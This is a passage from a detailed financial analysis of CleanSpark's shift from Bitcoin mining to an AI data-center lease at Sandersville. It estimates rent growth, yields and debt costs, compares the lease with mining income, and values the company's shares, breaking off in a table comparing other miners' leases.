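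One possible reason is cooling. Sealed cooling systems save water but use more electricity than evaporative ones, which may leave less power for computers, especially in a Georgia summer. The tenant may also want a larger safety margin.

### How the rent probably rises

The average rent of $330 million a year is about $1.89 million per MW of critical IT load. CleanSpark will earn less than that at first because the rent rises each year. The company hasn't published the rate of increase, but its two revenue totals allow an estimate.

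The first 20 years bring in $6.6 billion. The extensions add $5 billion over ten years, or $500 million a year, which is about 50% more than the average for the initial term. If the rent rises by the same percentage every year for all 30 years, the total after *n* years is:

*total rent = first-year rent × ((1 + g)ⁿ − 1) ÷ g*

For the rent to total $6.6 billion after 20 years and $11.6 billion after 30, the annual increase *g* must be about 2.9% and the first-year rent about $249 million. Because CleanSpark's totals are rounded, the increase could be anywhere from about 2.7% to 3.1%, so the lease may specify 3%.

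In the table, yield on cost is annual NOI divided by the landlord's construction cost. CleanSpark estimates that cost at $10–12 million per MW, or $1.75–2.1 billion for 175 MW. All the figures except the average rent are derived, and they assume the full building earns rent from the first day.

| Year of lease | Rent | Rent per MW of critical IT load | Yield if building costs $1.75 billion | Yield if building costs $2.1 billion |
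| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $249 million | $1.42 million | 14% | 12% |
| 10 | $321 million | $1.83 million | 18% | 15% |
| 20 | $426 million | $2.44 million | 24% | 20% |
| Average over 20 years | $330 million | $1.89 million | 19% | 16% |

On this estimate, the rent doesn't reach its average until about the 11th year, so the starting yield of 12–14% is a better measure of CleanSpark's likely return in the late 2020s than the average yield of 16–19%.

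The estimate would be wrong if the rent resets when the tenant extends. For example, if rent rose by only 2% a year during the first 20 years, first-year rent would be about $272 million, and rent would have to jump by roughly 13% at the start of the extensions for the total to reach $11.6 billion.

### Is $1.75–2.1 billion the full cost?

The yields may also be too high because they leave out the cost of borrowing during construction. CleanSpark (2026) announced in September that it had priced $2.276 billion of secured notes, about $180 million more than its highest estimate of the building's cost. Gary Vecchiarelli had said in August that the company wanted to borrow a little over 90% of the project's cost and had already funded the rest.

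Those statements don't fit a total cost of $2.1 billion, most likely because the notes also cover fees, cash reserves and interest until rent begins. Developers often leave these items out of a cost per MW. The estimated cost of the building could also have risen.

If the whole project costs $2.276 billion, the starting yield is about 11%. If that sum is only 90% of the total, the project costs about $2.5 billion and the starting yield is just under 10%. Either yield is still a reasonable return on a building with a strong tenant, but much less than 19%.

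### What $6.6 billion is worth today

Rent due in the 2040s is worth much less than the same amount paid now. Discounted at 8% a year, roughly the interest rate on the notes, the estimated 20 years of rent are worth about $3 billion when the lease begins. That is well above the cost of the building but less than half of the $6.6 billion headline figure.

The ten years of extensions would bring in $5 billion in rent, but at the same discount rate they would add only about $0.7 billion in present value, and they aren't guaranteed. The tenant will probably stay if market rents in the late 2040s are higher than the extension rent, but if they are lower, it can leave or ask for a better deal. If it left, CleanSpark would own a 20-year-old data center that could need expensive changes before it suited another customer.

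### How the rent compares with mining

The rent averages about $151 per MWh, based on the 2.19 million MWh that 250 MW could supply in a year. In the first year, it is about $114 per MWh. The tenant also pays for power, so the rent is best compared with mining revenue after electricity costs.

The table applies CleanSpark's estimated company-wide mining margins to Sandersville, as if the mine ran at full capacity all year. The last two mining rows use the hashprices on those dates and a power cost of $51–56 per MWh.

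| Use of the site | Income per MWh after power | Income per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mining, July–September 2025 | $71 | $155 million |
| Mining, January–March 2026 | $33–37 | $72–81 million |
| Mining, July–September 2026 | $16–21 | $35–46 million |
| Mining, November 30, 2026 | $11–16 | $23–34 million |
| Mining, December 6, 2026 | Below zero | None, if the mine shuts down |
| Lease, first year | $114 | $249 million |
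| Lease, 20-year average | $151 | $330 million |

Hashprice would have to be about $66 for mining to match the first-year rent at a power cost of $56 per MWh. That is about two and a half times its level on November 30 and 65% above its average in November 2025. Even if bitcoin's price rose that much, higher difficulty would offset part of the gain.

The lease requires far more capital, though. Spread evenly over 20 years, the building's $1.75–2.1 billion cost comes to $40–48 per MWh, leaving $66–74 per MWh in the first year before interest. The notes carry 7.875% interest, according to NewsBTC's *CleanSpark Prices $2.276B Secured Notes For Sandersville Data Center* (2026). That is about $179 million a year, or $82 per MWh.

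First-year rent would therefore cover the interest but leave only about $32 per MWh, less than the annual share of the building's cost. CleanSpark would need rising rent or cheaper borrowing to make up the difference.

Mining still looks worse after equipment costs, because CleanSpark's mining margin stopped covering depreciation in October 2025. The case for the lease is therefore strong even after allowing for the building, but weaker than comparing $151 with $16–21 suggests.

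CleanSpark may also lose little mining income when it gives up the site. It would still have about 777 MW of live capacity, and its machines drew an average of 720 MW across all sites in January–March 2026, so most of the machines now running could, in principle, run at its other sites. But CleanSpark would have to move the Sandersville machines and keep the other sites almost full, and some of those sites may have higher power prices.

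### Construction up to December 2026

In May 2026, CleanSpark's managers estimated that a data center would take 14–18 months from lease to delivery, according to Barchart. The schedule for the first hall at Sandersville fits that range, but the rest of the building may take slightly longer.

By August, site preparation had been under way for months, and CleanSpark had hired the tenant's preferred firms to manage engineering and construction. Schultz said the main contractor makes much of its power, plumbing and cooling equipment in the United States and builds parts of the data center in factories. Using a contractor the tenant already trusts should reduce arguments over the design. The choice also suggests that the tenant had more influence over who would build the site than CleanSpark's earlier plan with Submer implied.

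CleanSpark said the equipment it had ordered and prepaid by then was what it needed "to meet Sandersville RFS date". RFS means "ready for service", the point at which the tenant can start using the space. The equipment could be for the whole building or only for the first hall.

The balance sheet suggests that CleanSpark hadn't paid for most of the equipment by the end of June. Transformers, generators and cooling equipment for a project this size would normally cost several hundred million dollars, but "Other long-term assets", where such payments would probably appear, had grown by only $74 million since September 2025. CleanSpark may have paid much more in July and early August, or "prepaid" may mean only that it had paid the deposits its suppliers required. Either would secure a place in the manufacturers' queues, but if CleanSpark had paid only deposits, it would still have large bills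 to pay.

The September notes provided the funding that had been the main gap in the plan. In August, Quartr's *CleanSpark (CLSK) Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026) still listed a need for more capital at Sandersville. CFi.CN reported that by late November the project was fully financed and under construction, with the first hall still due in October–December 2027. CleanSpark had kept to its schedule for the first four months, but it had yet to do the harder work of installing and testing the power and cooling systems.

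### Effects on Washington County

CleanSpark's description of Sandersville as a "community-supported campus" is weak evidence of what residents think, because the company had good reason to present the site that way to its tenant and lenders.

The mine employed over 20 people in 2022, when it used 80 MW. Some of that work will end when the mining machines leave, but the tenant or its contractors will need people to run the data center. Construction will bring more jobs for a year or two, though perhaps fewer than the project's cost suggests. According to AllInvestView, CleanSpark expects supply chain changes, including factory-built equipment, to cut on-site labor by up to 70%. That would help the schedule but reduce local construction work.

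Georgia taxes property on 40% of its market value. If the county valued the building at its estimated cost, the taxable amount would be $700–840 million, and each percentage point of the tax rate would raise $7–8.4 million a year. The tenant's computers could be worth several times as much as the building. But Georgia counties often reduce taxes to attract large projects, so the actual revenue depends on any agreement with the county. The tenant pays the tax under the lease, so it has a direct interest in any such agreement.

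At full capacity, the site uses as much electricity as roughly 200,000 American homes. At CleanSpark's average prices, its power bill would be $112–123 million a year, making it a very important customer for a small city's utility. Schultz said utilities don't mind who pays the bill as long as someone does. Running the mine until the tenant is ready avoids a long gap in the utility's sales.

The utility may lose some flexibility, though. A Bitcoin mine can switch off on the hottest and coldest days, and if the new tenant won't, the same 250 MW could be harder to supply.

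**Water and noise.** Sudock told investors that modern data centers had cut their water use to "near zero". He was talking about the industry, and some operators still use evaporative cooling, which consumes water. Water use at Sandersville will depend on which cooling system the tenant chooses. The move may reduce noise near the old mine, but cooling equipment and regular generator tests could add noise at the new parcel. How much neighbors notice will depend on how far the equipment is from homes and on any sound barriers.

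### What could delay the project or raise its cost

CleanSpark has never delivered a large AI data center, and its tenant is entitled to one on a fixed schedule. If the full building opened six months late, CleanSpark would lose about $125 million of first-year rent and pay roughly $90 million in interest during the delay. It might recover some of that rent at the end if the 20-year lease term begins only on delivery, but a rent reduction would add to the loss. If the tenant ended the lease, CleanSpark would have an unfinished building and a large debt.

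The company says it has already dealt with the most common causes of delay, because the power is live, it has ordered the equipment that takes longest to arrive, and the contractor knows what the tenant wants. These are advantages, especially the live power, but a shortage of electricians or a failed test late in the project could still cause delays. A problem with a factory-built module could also affect every hall that uses the same design.

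Cost overruns are a separate risk because CleanSpark pays for the building, while the tenant pays the running costs. A 10% overrun on the midpoint of the company's estimate would add about $190 million and lower the starting yield from about 13% to 12%. Vecchiarelli said in August that CleanSpark was "positioned extremely well" to finish on time and on budget. Ordering equipment early should protect it from some price increases, but the construction contract determines whether CleanSpark or the contractor pays for other overruns. If CleanSpark agreed to reimburse the contractor's costs with no firm cap, it would still bear most of that risk.

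The project also depends entirely on one customer. CleanSpark says it chose a tenant with very strong credit and a long lease. That protects it well against unpaid rent, but less well if the tenant's plans change before delivery, when a missed deadline could allow the tenant to end the lease. Finishing on time is therefore CleanSpark's best protection for the 20 years of income that follow.

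## Paying for the shift with convertible notes, Bitcoin and project debt

CleanSpark has paid for land, power and construction mostly with borrowed money, because it won't collect rent at Sandersville until late 2027 and by mid-2026 mining wasn't quite covering overheads. Its debt rose from $821 million in September 2025 to about $4.1 billion after the Sandersville notes of September 2026.

### Borrowing $1.15 billion at no interest

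On November 13, 2025, CleanSpark completed the sale of $1.15 billion of convertible notes, debt that holders may exchange for shares at a set price (CleanSpark, 2025). The notes pay no interest and mature on February 15, 2032. The conversion price was about $19.16 a share, 27.5% above the market price of $15.03, so a $1,000 note converts into about 52 shares. Until August 2031, holders can convert only under certain conditions. CleanSpark can settle a conversion in cash, shares or both.

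If the shares reached $30, a $1,000 note would be worth about $1,566 and the whole issue about $1.8 billion. If the shares stay below $19.16, holders get back $1,000 per note in 2032, provided CleanSpark can pay.

Investors accept no interest because the right to convert the notes into shares is valuable. CleanSpark's secured debt yielded 8.25% in September 2026. At that rate, $1,000 due in 2032 was worth about $610 when CleanSpark sold the notes, so buyers in effect paid the other $390 for the chance to profit from a higher share price. CleanSpark avoids about $95 million a year in interest, but shareholders give up part of any large gain.

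Many convertible notes go to hedge funds that don't necessarily believe in the company. They bet against its shares while holding the notes and try to profit from swings in the price. Volatile shares make the conversion right more valuable, which helps explain why miners issue these notes so often. Listed miners had announced more than $12 billion of convertible notes in the previous year, according to The Energy Mag's *CleanSpark Upsizes Convertible Bonds to $1.15B as Bitcoin Miner Debt Wave Accelerates* (2025).

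### Was the share buyback a good use of the money?

CleanSpark used about $460 million of the proceeds, or 40%, to buy back 30.6 million shares from investors in the notes at about $15.03 each. This retired roughly 11% of the shares then outstanding. In December 2024, it had also sold $650 million of interest-free convertible notes due in 2030 and bought back about $145 million of shares, according to its law firm Katten. Those shares cost about $12.33 each.

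The 2025 buyback looks like a good decision if the shares do well. Converting all the new notes would create about 60 million shares, but CleanSpark has already bought back 30.6 million, so the net increase would be about 29.4 million. The company would have kept $690 million in exchange, or about $23.50 per net new share, well above the market price at the time.

If the shares stay below $19.16, CleanSpark has to repay the full $1.15 billion, including the $460 million it spent on its own shares. At a share price of $10, the shares it bought would be worth $306 million, a loss of about $154 million. CleanSpark paid $15.03 a share, but because it later had to borrow at 8.25%, the shares would need to be worth about $16.30 by November 2026, or nearly $18 by early 2028, for it to break even.

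The timing was also poor because CleanSpark bought the shares early in a fiscal year in which it lost $987 million. The $460 million it spent on them would have covered its own contribution to Sandersville and left money for a second project.

CleanSpark planned to use some of the remaining proceeds to repay loans backed by bitcoin. Its short-term debt fell from $177 million to $2 million by June 2026, which is consistent with that plan. The repayment and fees left roughly $500 million for land, power, construction and other costs.

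### Borrowing against bitcoin

CleanSpark can borrow against its bitcoin without selling it. In September 2025 it had credit lines of $300 million from Coinbase Prime and $100 million from Two Prime, according to The Energy Mag's *CleanSpark Taps Two Prime for $100M Bitcoin-Backed Loan at ~7.7% Interest* (2025). Both were revolving, so CleanSpark could borrow, repay and borrow again up to those limits. The Two Prime line ran for one year and required bitcoin worth 160% of the loan at the start.

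On those terms, borrowing $400 million requires $640 million of bitcoin. The table assumes that Coinbase Prime required the same ratio and that CleanSpark still has both credit lines. It uses the 13,530 BTC the company held on September 30, 2026. The $44,000 price is implied by the December 6 hashprice, and $30,000 represents a hypothetical further fall.

| Bitcoin price | Value of 13,530 BTC | Most CleanSpark could borrow |
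| --- | --- | --- |
| $83,600 (September 30) | $1,131 million | $400 million |
| $58,000 (late November) | $785 million | $400 million |
| $44,000 | $595 million | $372 million |
| $30,000 | $406 million | $254 million |

The Bitcoin that CleanSpark valued at $1.1 billion in its annual results had lost about $346 million in value by the time the company published them. CFi.CN puts the company's liquidity at $1.3 billion, including about $200 million in cash. At late November's Bitcoin price, the same cash and Bitcoin were worth about $990 million.

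Bitcoin-backed loans are riskier for a miner than they look, because when bitcoin falls, the lender can ask for more collateral just as mining income drops. If CleanSpark can't provide it, the lender may sell the coins after their price has fallen. Using money from convertible notes to repay the loans was sensible, since the notes require no extra collateral if bitcoin falls.

### Options, lending and sales

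CleanSpark also tries to earn income from its coins. One common method is to sell call options, which give the buyer the right to purchase bitcoin at a set price. The seller keeps the fee the buyer pays for the option but gives up any gain above the set price. A company can also lend coins for a fee, at the risk that the borrower won't return them.

CleanSpark has earned little from derivatives. It gained $12.6 million on them in the nine months to June 2026, less than 1% of the value of its bitcoin at the start of that period. It made $11.8 million in October–December but lost nearly $5 million in January–March. Its bitcoin lost $746 million in value over the nine months, and the gains from derivatives offset less than 2% of that.

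Selling coins raises much more. In July–September 2026, CleanSpark mined 1,708 BTC and sold 2,102. At the quarter's average price of about $70,800, the sales would have brought in roughly $149 million. About $28 million of that would have come from the 394 coins it sold beyond what it mined. Bitcoin was near $58,000 by late November, so the sales look good in hindsight.

CoinLab reports that Gary Vecchiarelli, the chief financial officer, told investors in November that selling slightly more Bitcoin than the company mines could fund growth without new debt or shares. CleanSpark plans to keep selling most of its new coins to pay running costs, and may use its reserve for AI projects and acquisitions.

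CleanSpark could arguably go further and hold more cash in place of bitcoin, which would make it safer. Keeping $785 million of bitcoin while borrowing at 8.25% makes sense only if bitcoin is likely to rise by more than 8.25% a year, or if the company needs the coins as an emergency reserve. The second reason is stronger, but a reserve that can lose 30% of its value in two months isn't very dependable.

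### Why investors lent against Sandersville

Project debt is backed mainly by one building and its lease, and the borrower is usually a subsidiary that owns little else. Lenders expect the tenant's rent to pay the interest, and they can claim the project's assets if the subsidiary defaults. A new landlord can therefore borrow far more than its own finances would support, provided it has a creditworthy tenant and finishes the building.

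In September 2026, CleanSpark priced $2.276 billion of 7.875% secured notes for Sandersville, maturing in 2031. CleanSpark hasn't named its tenant, but The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* identifies it as Meta. That fits CleanSpark's description of the tenant as a technology company with a very strong credit rating.

Asset managers bought the notes, ordering about $10 billion, more than four times the amount on sale, according to 东方财富网's *Meta关联数据中心垃圾债因需求火爆而溢价发行* (2026), a Chinese wire story. They paid 98.5 cents for each dollar of debt, which raised the yield to 8.25%.

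The large orders don't mean CleanSpark got a good deal. The Information reports that the company had to offer investors big concessions, and a high yield attracts orders. Investors also tend to ask for more than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order.

Other data center developers paid less to borrow. Stanciuc's *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds* (2026) reports that Cipher sold bonds in June for a Texas site that Amazon had taken under a 15-year lease. Core Scientific sold notes in April, on terms given in Cooley's *Core Scientific Prices $3.3 Billion Senior Secured Notes Offering* (2026). Applied Digital borrowed for a 200 MW project in North Dakota, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Lowenstein Represents Applied Digital in Pricing of $2.15 Billion*. The yields for Core Scientific and Applied Digital are estimates that assume the notes run for about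 five years.

| Borrower | Amount | Interest rate | Price per $100 of debt | Yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cipher | $810 million | – | – | 6.25% |
| Applied Digital | $2.15 billion | 6.75% | $98 | about 7.2% |
| Core Scientific | $3.3 billion | 7.75% | $99.25 | about 7.9% |
| CleanSpark | $2.276 billion | 7.875% | $98.50 | 8.25% |

Cipher is the most useful comparison because both landlords have large technology companies as tenants. The two-percentage-point gap would cost CleanSpark about $45 million a year on its notes. Cipher borrowed much less and had already worked with Amazon, while CleanSpark has never delivered an AI data center. Borrowing also seems to have become harder for lower-rated companies between June and September.

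All of this debt is high-yield, or "junk", which means it has a higher risk of default than investment-grade debt. Meta's credit alone doesn't make the notes investment-grade, because the tenant may be able to leave if the landlord misses its deadlines, and there is no rent to pay the interest until the building opens.

TeraWulf planned to return to the debt market in December with a $5 billion sale of high-yield bonds for its Kentucky data center projects, according to The News International's *AI data center developer TeraWulf announces high-yield debt sale* (2026). A sale that large could make it harder for CleanSpark to sell debt for its next project, or at least give it a recent price to match.

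### Where the money for Sandersville comes from and goes

If the notes cover about 90% of the project's cost, as Vecchiarelli intended, CleanSpark's own share, or equity, is about $250 million.

The table shows estimates of how the money might be spent at the low and high ends of CleanSpark's range for the building. The estimates assume that interest accrues from October 2026 and that the project pays it from this money until the end of 2027.

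| | Building costs $1.75 billion | Building costs $2.1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Sources** | | |
| Secured notes | $2,276 million | $2,276 million |
| CleanSpark's share | $250 million | $250 million |
| **Total** | **$2,526 million** | **$2,526 million** |
| **Uses** | | |
| Building | $1,750 million | $2,100 million |
| Discount on the notes | $34 million | $34 million |
| Interest for 15 months | $224 million | $224 million |
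| Left for fees, reserves and overruns | $518 million | $168 million |
| **Total** | **$2,526 million** | **$2,526 million** |

The second column is more plausible, because CleanSpark would have little reason to pay 7.875% interest on $518 million it didn't expect to need. The building may well cost around $2.1 billion or more. CleanSpark's notes come to $13 million per MW of critical IT load, compared with $10.75 million for Applied Digital's. Either Sandersville is more expensive or its notes cover a larger share of the costs.

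The remaining $168 million would be about 8% of the building's cost before fees, and interest on unspent money would add to it. That is a useful cushion, but one serious problem could use it up.

CleanSpark's risk depends heavily on any guarantees it gives. Without one, noteholders would mainly have to rely on the project for repayment, and if it failed, CleanSpark would lose its investment there but not necessarily its bitcoin or other sites. Lenders to unfinished projects often want the parent company to guarantee completion. If CleanSpark did, it could have to use its other assets to cover a large cost overrun.

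### $4.1 billion of debt against one lease

| Debt | Amount | Due | Interest per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convertible notes sold in 2024 | $650 million | 2030 | None |
| Sandersville secured notes | $2,276 million | 2031 | $179 million |
| Convertible notes sold in 2025 | $1,150 million | February 2032 | None |
| **Total** | **$4,076 million** | | **$179 million** |

The total is about 12 times the $330 million of net operating income that CleanSpark expects from Sandersville in an average year, and more than 16 times the estimated first-year rent of $249 million. The secured notes alone are about nine times first-year rent.

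Rent from Sandersville looks sufficient to cover its interest in 2028, once the building is full. First-year rent would be about 1.4 times the interest, leaving roughly $70 million. But that would cover only about half of CleanSpark's overheads, which are running at about $146 million a year excluding share-based pay.

Repaying the debt is harder. The lease lasts until the late 2040s, but all of the debt matures between 2030 and early 2032. CleanSpark will almost certainly need to refinance, because even if it put all the rent left after interest toward the Sandersville notes, it would have repaid only around $300 million by late 2031, or 13% of what it owes on them.

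Refinancing could go well, because by 2031 lenders would be lending against a finished building with several years of rent from Meta, which should be much safer than a construction site. If CleanSpark could refinance the full amount at Cipher's 6.25%, it would save about $37 million a year. If interest rates were higher or lenders no longer wanted to fund data centers, it would have to pay more or contribute its own money.

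The company also has less capacity to absorb losses than it did a year earlier. Shareholders' equity, the accounting value of its assets minus its debts, fell from $2.18 billion in September 2025 to $761 million in June 2026, nearly all because of losses and the share buyback. The accounts probably understate what the company is worth, because they don't include the full value of the lease or of scarce grid power.

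### Can CleanSpark keep growing without new shares?

Vecchiarelli told investors in November 2025 that CleanSpark hadn't issued "a single share" through an equity offering that year (CleanSpark (2025)). After the buyback, the number of shares outstanding actually fell by about 10%, from 284 million in September 2025 to 257 million in June 2026.

But convertible notes may later be exchanged for shares, which would dilute existing shareholders. The 2025 notes could add about 60 million shares and the 2024 notes about 44 million, together equal to 40% of the June share count. With the 2024 notes, CleanSpark bought capped calls, which are options that compensate it for some of that dilution. It also pays employees partly in shares, at a cost of $38.7 million in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, up from $10.6 million a year earlier.

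Conversion would dilute shareholders, but only after the shares had done well. Shareholders would be worse off if the share price stayed low, because noteholders would not convert and CleanSpark would owe $1.8 billion in cash. It might then have to sell many more shares at a much lower price.

CleanSpark probably won't need to issue new shares for Sandersville if the site opens on time. At the recent rate, cash overheads from December 2026 to early 2028 would total around $170 million. The company's $205 million of cash could cover that even if mining earned nothing after power costs, though little would be left for other projects. CleanSpark could also sell bitcoin.

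CleanSpark could afford a six-month delay if nothing else went wrong. The interest would be roughly $90 million, equal to around 1,550 BTC at $58,000 or 2,050 at $44,000, and the company has enough coins to cover it. A long delay combined with a construction overrun and another fall in bitcoin's price would be more dangerous, because the same reserve would have to pay for everything. If Meta also ended the lease, selling bitcoin wouldn't solve the problem.

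The claim is much less convincing for Texas. Buildings for the whole 885 MW portfolio would cost about $6–7.5 billion. Even if lenders covered 90%, CleanSpark would have to contribute $600–750 million. That would take at least 10,300 BTC at $58,000 each, and at $44,000 it would take more than the company owns.

A smaller project, such as the first 207 MW at Sealy, is more realistic. That capacity could support about 145 MW of critical IT load. At Sandersville's estimated full cost, CleanSpark's 10% share would be around $210 million, which it could pay with about 3,600 BTC at late November's price. If lenders asked for 20% instead, CleanSpark would have to pay twice as much, using more than half of its bitcoin.

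CleanSpark can probably build one more campus without selling shares, especially if it waits for Sandersville to open and reduces its borrowing costs. Developing all its Texas sites at once would likely require new shares, more convertible notes or a partner that takes part of the profit.

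## How investors valued the shift

CleanSpark's share price fell from $22 in October 2025 to $9.35 in October 2026, and the company signed its first AI tenant during that year. At the lower price, existing shareholders would give up a larger stake if CleanSpark sold stock to pay for a large Texas project. Raising $600 million would have required selling about 27 million shares at $22, but about 64 million at $9.35, a quarter of the number outstanding.

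### Share prices since the move into AI

| Date | Event | Share price | Bitcoin price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 20, 2025 | CleanSpark announces its move into AI | about $22, up 13% | about $100,000 (October–December average) |
| November 2025 | Sale of $1.15 billion of convertible notes | $15.03 | as above |
| July 13, 2026 | Last close before the Sandersville lease | $12.36 | about $58,500 (June 30) |
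| July 14, high | Lease announced | about $15.10, up 22% | $70,800 (July–September average) |
| July 14, close | | $13.45 | as above |
| August 5, close | Two days after the Texas audit order | $13.51 | as above |
| August 6, close | Hours before quarterly results | $12.75 | as above |
| October 15, close | Day before Cantor Fitzgerald cuts its target | $9.35 | $83,600 (September 30) |
| November 24 | Annual results; Texas exclusivity has expired | – | about $59,900 |

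The first price comes from Bloomberg, and the July 13 close comes from The Block's *CleanSpark signs $6.6 billion, 20-year data center lease* (2026). Kim's *CleanSpark Swings to $240mn Loss as Data Centre Pivot Deepens* (2026) gives the August 6 close and that day's 5.6% fall. The August 5 close follows from those two figures.

Two more share prices come from analysts' price targets, because news services report how far each target is above the latest share price. Needham's $23 target was 71% above it (Walen, 2026, *Needham & Company LLC Increases Cleanspark (NASDAQ:CLSK) Price Target to $23.00*), and Chardan's $19 target was 41.26% above it (Jones, 2026, *Cleanspark’s (CLSK) “Buy” Rating Reiterated at Chardan Capital*). Both give a share price of $13.45 for July 14. The October price is calculated the same way from Ryder (2026), *Cleanspark (NASDAQ:CLSK) Given New $19.00 Price Target at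 Cantor Fitzgerald*.

The bitcoin prices are rougher. The 2025 average comes from BitcoinMiningStock's *CleanSpark, Inc. Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. The June 30 figure is the value of CleanSpark's coins divided by the number it held, and the last is the price shown beside Baird's report on the annual results.

Despite CleanSpark's plans to host AI data centers, its shares performed much like bitcoin from October 2025 to July 2026, falling about 44% while bitcoin fell about 41%.

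Gains on AI news tended not to last. The hiring of Jeffrey Thomas and the move into AI had added roughly $700 million to CleanSpark's market value at the peak on October 20, but the shares lost about a third of their value in the weeks that followed. They rose 12% in the day after the November 2025 results but were down 23% after 30 days, according to AllInvestView's *CleanSpark, Inc. Q4 2025 Earnings Recap* (2025). The lease had also added about $700 million at its peak on July 14, but only $280 million by the close.

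### CleanSpark as a Bitcoin miner

One way to value CleanSpark is to add the value of its mining profits to the bitcoin and cash it holds, then subtract its debts. Another is to price each megawatt of its power, assigning more to those that an AI tenant has leased or might lease.

The first method gives a negative value at late 2026 prices. CleanSpark's sites use about 6.3 million MWh a year at the early 2026 rate. At a margin of $16–21 per MWh, mining earns $100–130 million a year after power costs, which is less than the overheads of about $146 million. The mining business therefore adds no value unless conditions improve. CleanSpark has about $785 million of bitcoin at $58,000 a coin and $205 million of cash, but owes $1.8 billion on its convertible notes. This debt exceeds the bitcoin and cash by $810 million, before counting Sandersville and the notes secured on it.

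A full recovery in mining wouldn't justify the October share price either. Suppose bitcoin returned to $111,700 and the margin to $71 per MWh, as in the summer of 2025. Mining would then earn about $300 million a year after overheads. A buyer might pay only five times that, since the machines wear out quickly. Adding CleanSpark's bitcoin and cash and subtracting its convertible notes would give a value of about $5.50 a share.

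In October 2025, investors were paying for much more than CleanSpark's mining. At $22 a share, the company's market value was about $6.2 billion. Adding its debt and subtracting its cash and its bitcoin, which Kim reports was worth $1.48 billion that September, leaves about $5.5 billion for the business itself. That was 22 times what mining had earned after direct costs and overheads in a very good year. It was also over $5 million for each MW of live power, while a new mine costs $0.5–1 million per MW. The shares had already gained almost 140% that year, so investors had probably started paying for an AI business before CleanSpark said it would build one.

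### What the Sandersville lease is worth

Property investors often value a building by dividing a year's net operating income (NOI) by the annual return that buyers of similar buildings expect, known as the capitalization rate. If buyers expect 8%, a building with an NOI of $249 million is worth about $3.1 billion. The landlord's gain is that value minus the cost of construction.

The table uses the estimated first-year rent of $249 million and a project cost of $2.5 billion, including interest during construction. The last column replaces the rent with CleanSpark's average NOI of $330 million. Per-share figures use the 257 million shares outstanding in June 2026.

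| Return that buyers want | Value of finished building | Gain after costs | Gain per share | Gain using average NOI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6% | $4,150 million | $1,650 million | $6.42 | $3,000 million |
| 7% | $3,557 million | $1,057 million | $4.11 | $2,214 million |
| 8% | $3,113 million | $613 million | $2.38 | $1,625 million |
| 9% | $2,767 million | $267 million | $1.04 | $1,167 million |
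| 10% | $2,490 million | −$10 million | about zero | $800 million |

The gain is sensitive to the rate because it is a fairly small difference between two large numbers. Raising the rate from 8% to 9% lowers the building's value by 11% but cuts the gain by more than half.

First-year rent is a fairer basis for judging the lease than average NOI, since buyers who accept a 6–8% initial return usually do so partly because they expect the income to grow. Using average NOI makes the lease look much better.

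Bond yields give a rough idea of the right rate. Bonds backed by Cipher's Amazon lease yielded 6.25%, and CleanSpark's notes yielded 8.25%. A building's owner takes more risk than its lenders but also benefits from rising rent. A rate of 7–9% therefore seems reasonable for an unfinished building, and 6% would suit a finished one with a very strong tenant.

Even for a finished building, using 6% means being confident about what the building will be worth when the lease ends. To a buyer who wants an 8% annual return, the 20 years of rent are worth only about $3 billion. To earn that return after paying $4.15 billion, the buyer would need the building to be worth about $5.2 billion at the end of the lease, roughly twice what it cost to build.

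CleanSpark's shares closed up $1.09 on July 14, which matches the table at about 9%. At the day's high they were up $2.72, which matches it at just under 8%. The comparison is imperfect because some investors had expected a lease since May, when CleanSpark said it was negotiating with a lead tenant. Part of the gain may also have come from the Texas letter of intent. Still, a rise of about $1 was a plausible response to a $6.6 billion lease, since most of that money pays for the building or arrives many years from now.

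### Pricing the rest of CleanSpark's power

Most of CleanSpark's contracted power has no AI tenant, so its value depends on how much of it the company can lease. About 925 MW might suit AI: the 585 MW that ERCOT has approved in Texas and the 340 MW of potential capacity that an analyst counted in Georgia, Tennessee and Wyoming. Most of the other 634 MW is at small mines.

The table compares three outcomes. It values power used only for mining at $0.5 million per MW, the low end of what a mine costs to build. Where CleanSpark leases the 925 MW, the table uses the same gain per MW as at Sandersville, about $2.5 million if buyers want an 8% return and $6.6 million if they want 6%.

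| | No more AI leases, 8% return | All 925 MW leased, 8% return | All 925 MW leased, 6% return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandersville building, less its notes | $837 million | $837 million | $1,874 million |
| Power that might suit AI | $463 million | $2,266 million | $6,105 million |
| Other power | $317 million | $317 million | $317 million |
| Bitcoin at $58,000 | $785 million | $785 million | $785 million |
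| Cash | $205 million | $205 million | $205 million |
| Convertible notes | −$1,800 million | −$1,800 million | Holders convert |
| **Value to shareholders** | **$807 million** | **$2,610 million** | **$9,286 million** |
| Shares | 257 million | 257 million | 361 million |
| **Value per share** | **about $3** | **about $10** | **about $26** |

The Sandersville row subtracts only the $2.28 billion of notes because CleanSpark said in August that it had already funded its own share of the project. In the third outcome, noteholders convert their notes into shares, which removes the debt but increases the share count by 40% before any offset from the capped calls.

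The two leasing outcomes are generous because they count the gains as if CleanSpark had them today, when it would first have to find tenants, borrow billions of dollars and spend years building. The table also leaves out tax and overheads, and its share count may be slightly low. CleanSpark (2026) reported a loss of $239.8 million, or $0.89 a share, for April–June, which implies an average of about 269 million shares. Using that count would lower the first two values per share by nearly 5%.

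Subtracting all $1.8 billion of convertible notes is slightly too conservative, because the notes pay no interest. Discounted at the 8.25% yield on CleanSpark's secured debt, they are worth about $1.25 billion today. Using that figure would add about $2 a share to the first two outcomes.

Investors had become less optimistic by October, but at $9.35 a share, they were still paying for some future leases beyond the first. At Bitcoin's recent price of $83,600, the first two outcomes would rise to about $4.50 and $11.50 a share, and the share price was closer to the higher figure.

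### Comparing the rent with other miners' leases

Riot, a rival miner, has a 20-year lease worth $9.1 billion for 191 MW. That averages about $2.4 million per MW a year, 26% more than CleanSpark's $1.89 million. TeraWulf and Hut 8 had earlier leased sites to Fluidstack, a neocloud, with Google guaranteeing some of Fluidstack's obligations. TeraWulf announced its first Fluidstack leases in August 2025, and Hut 8 announced one in Louisiana that December.

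Average rents can be misleading when leases have different lengths, because rent usually rises each year and a longer lease includes more of the higher-rent years. The table therefore gives estimated first-year rents, which assume that the rent on every lease rises 2.9% a year, the estimated rate at Sandersville.

| Landlord | Length | Capacity | Total rent | Average rent per MW a year | Estimated first-year rent per MW |
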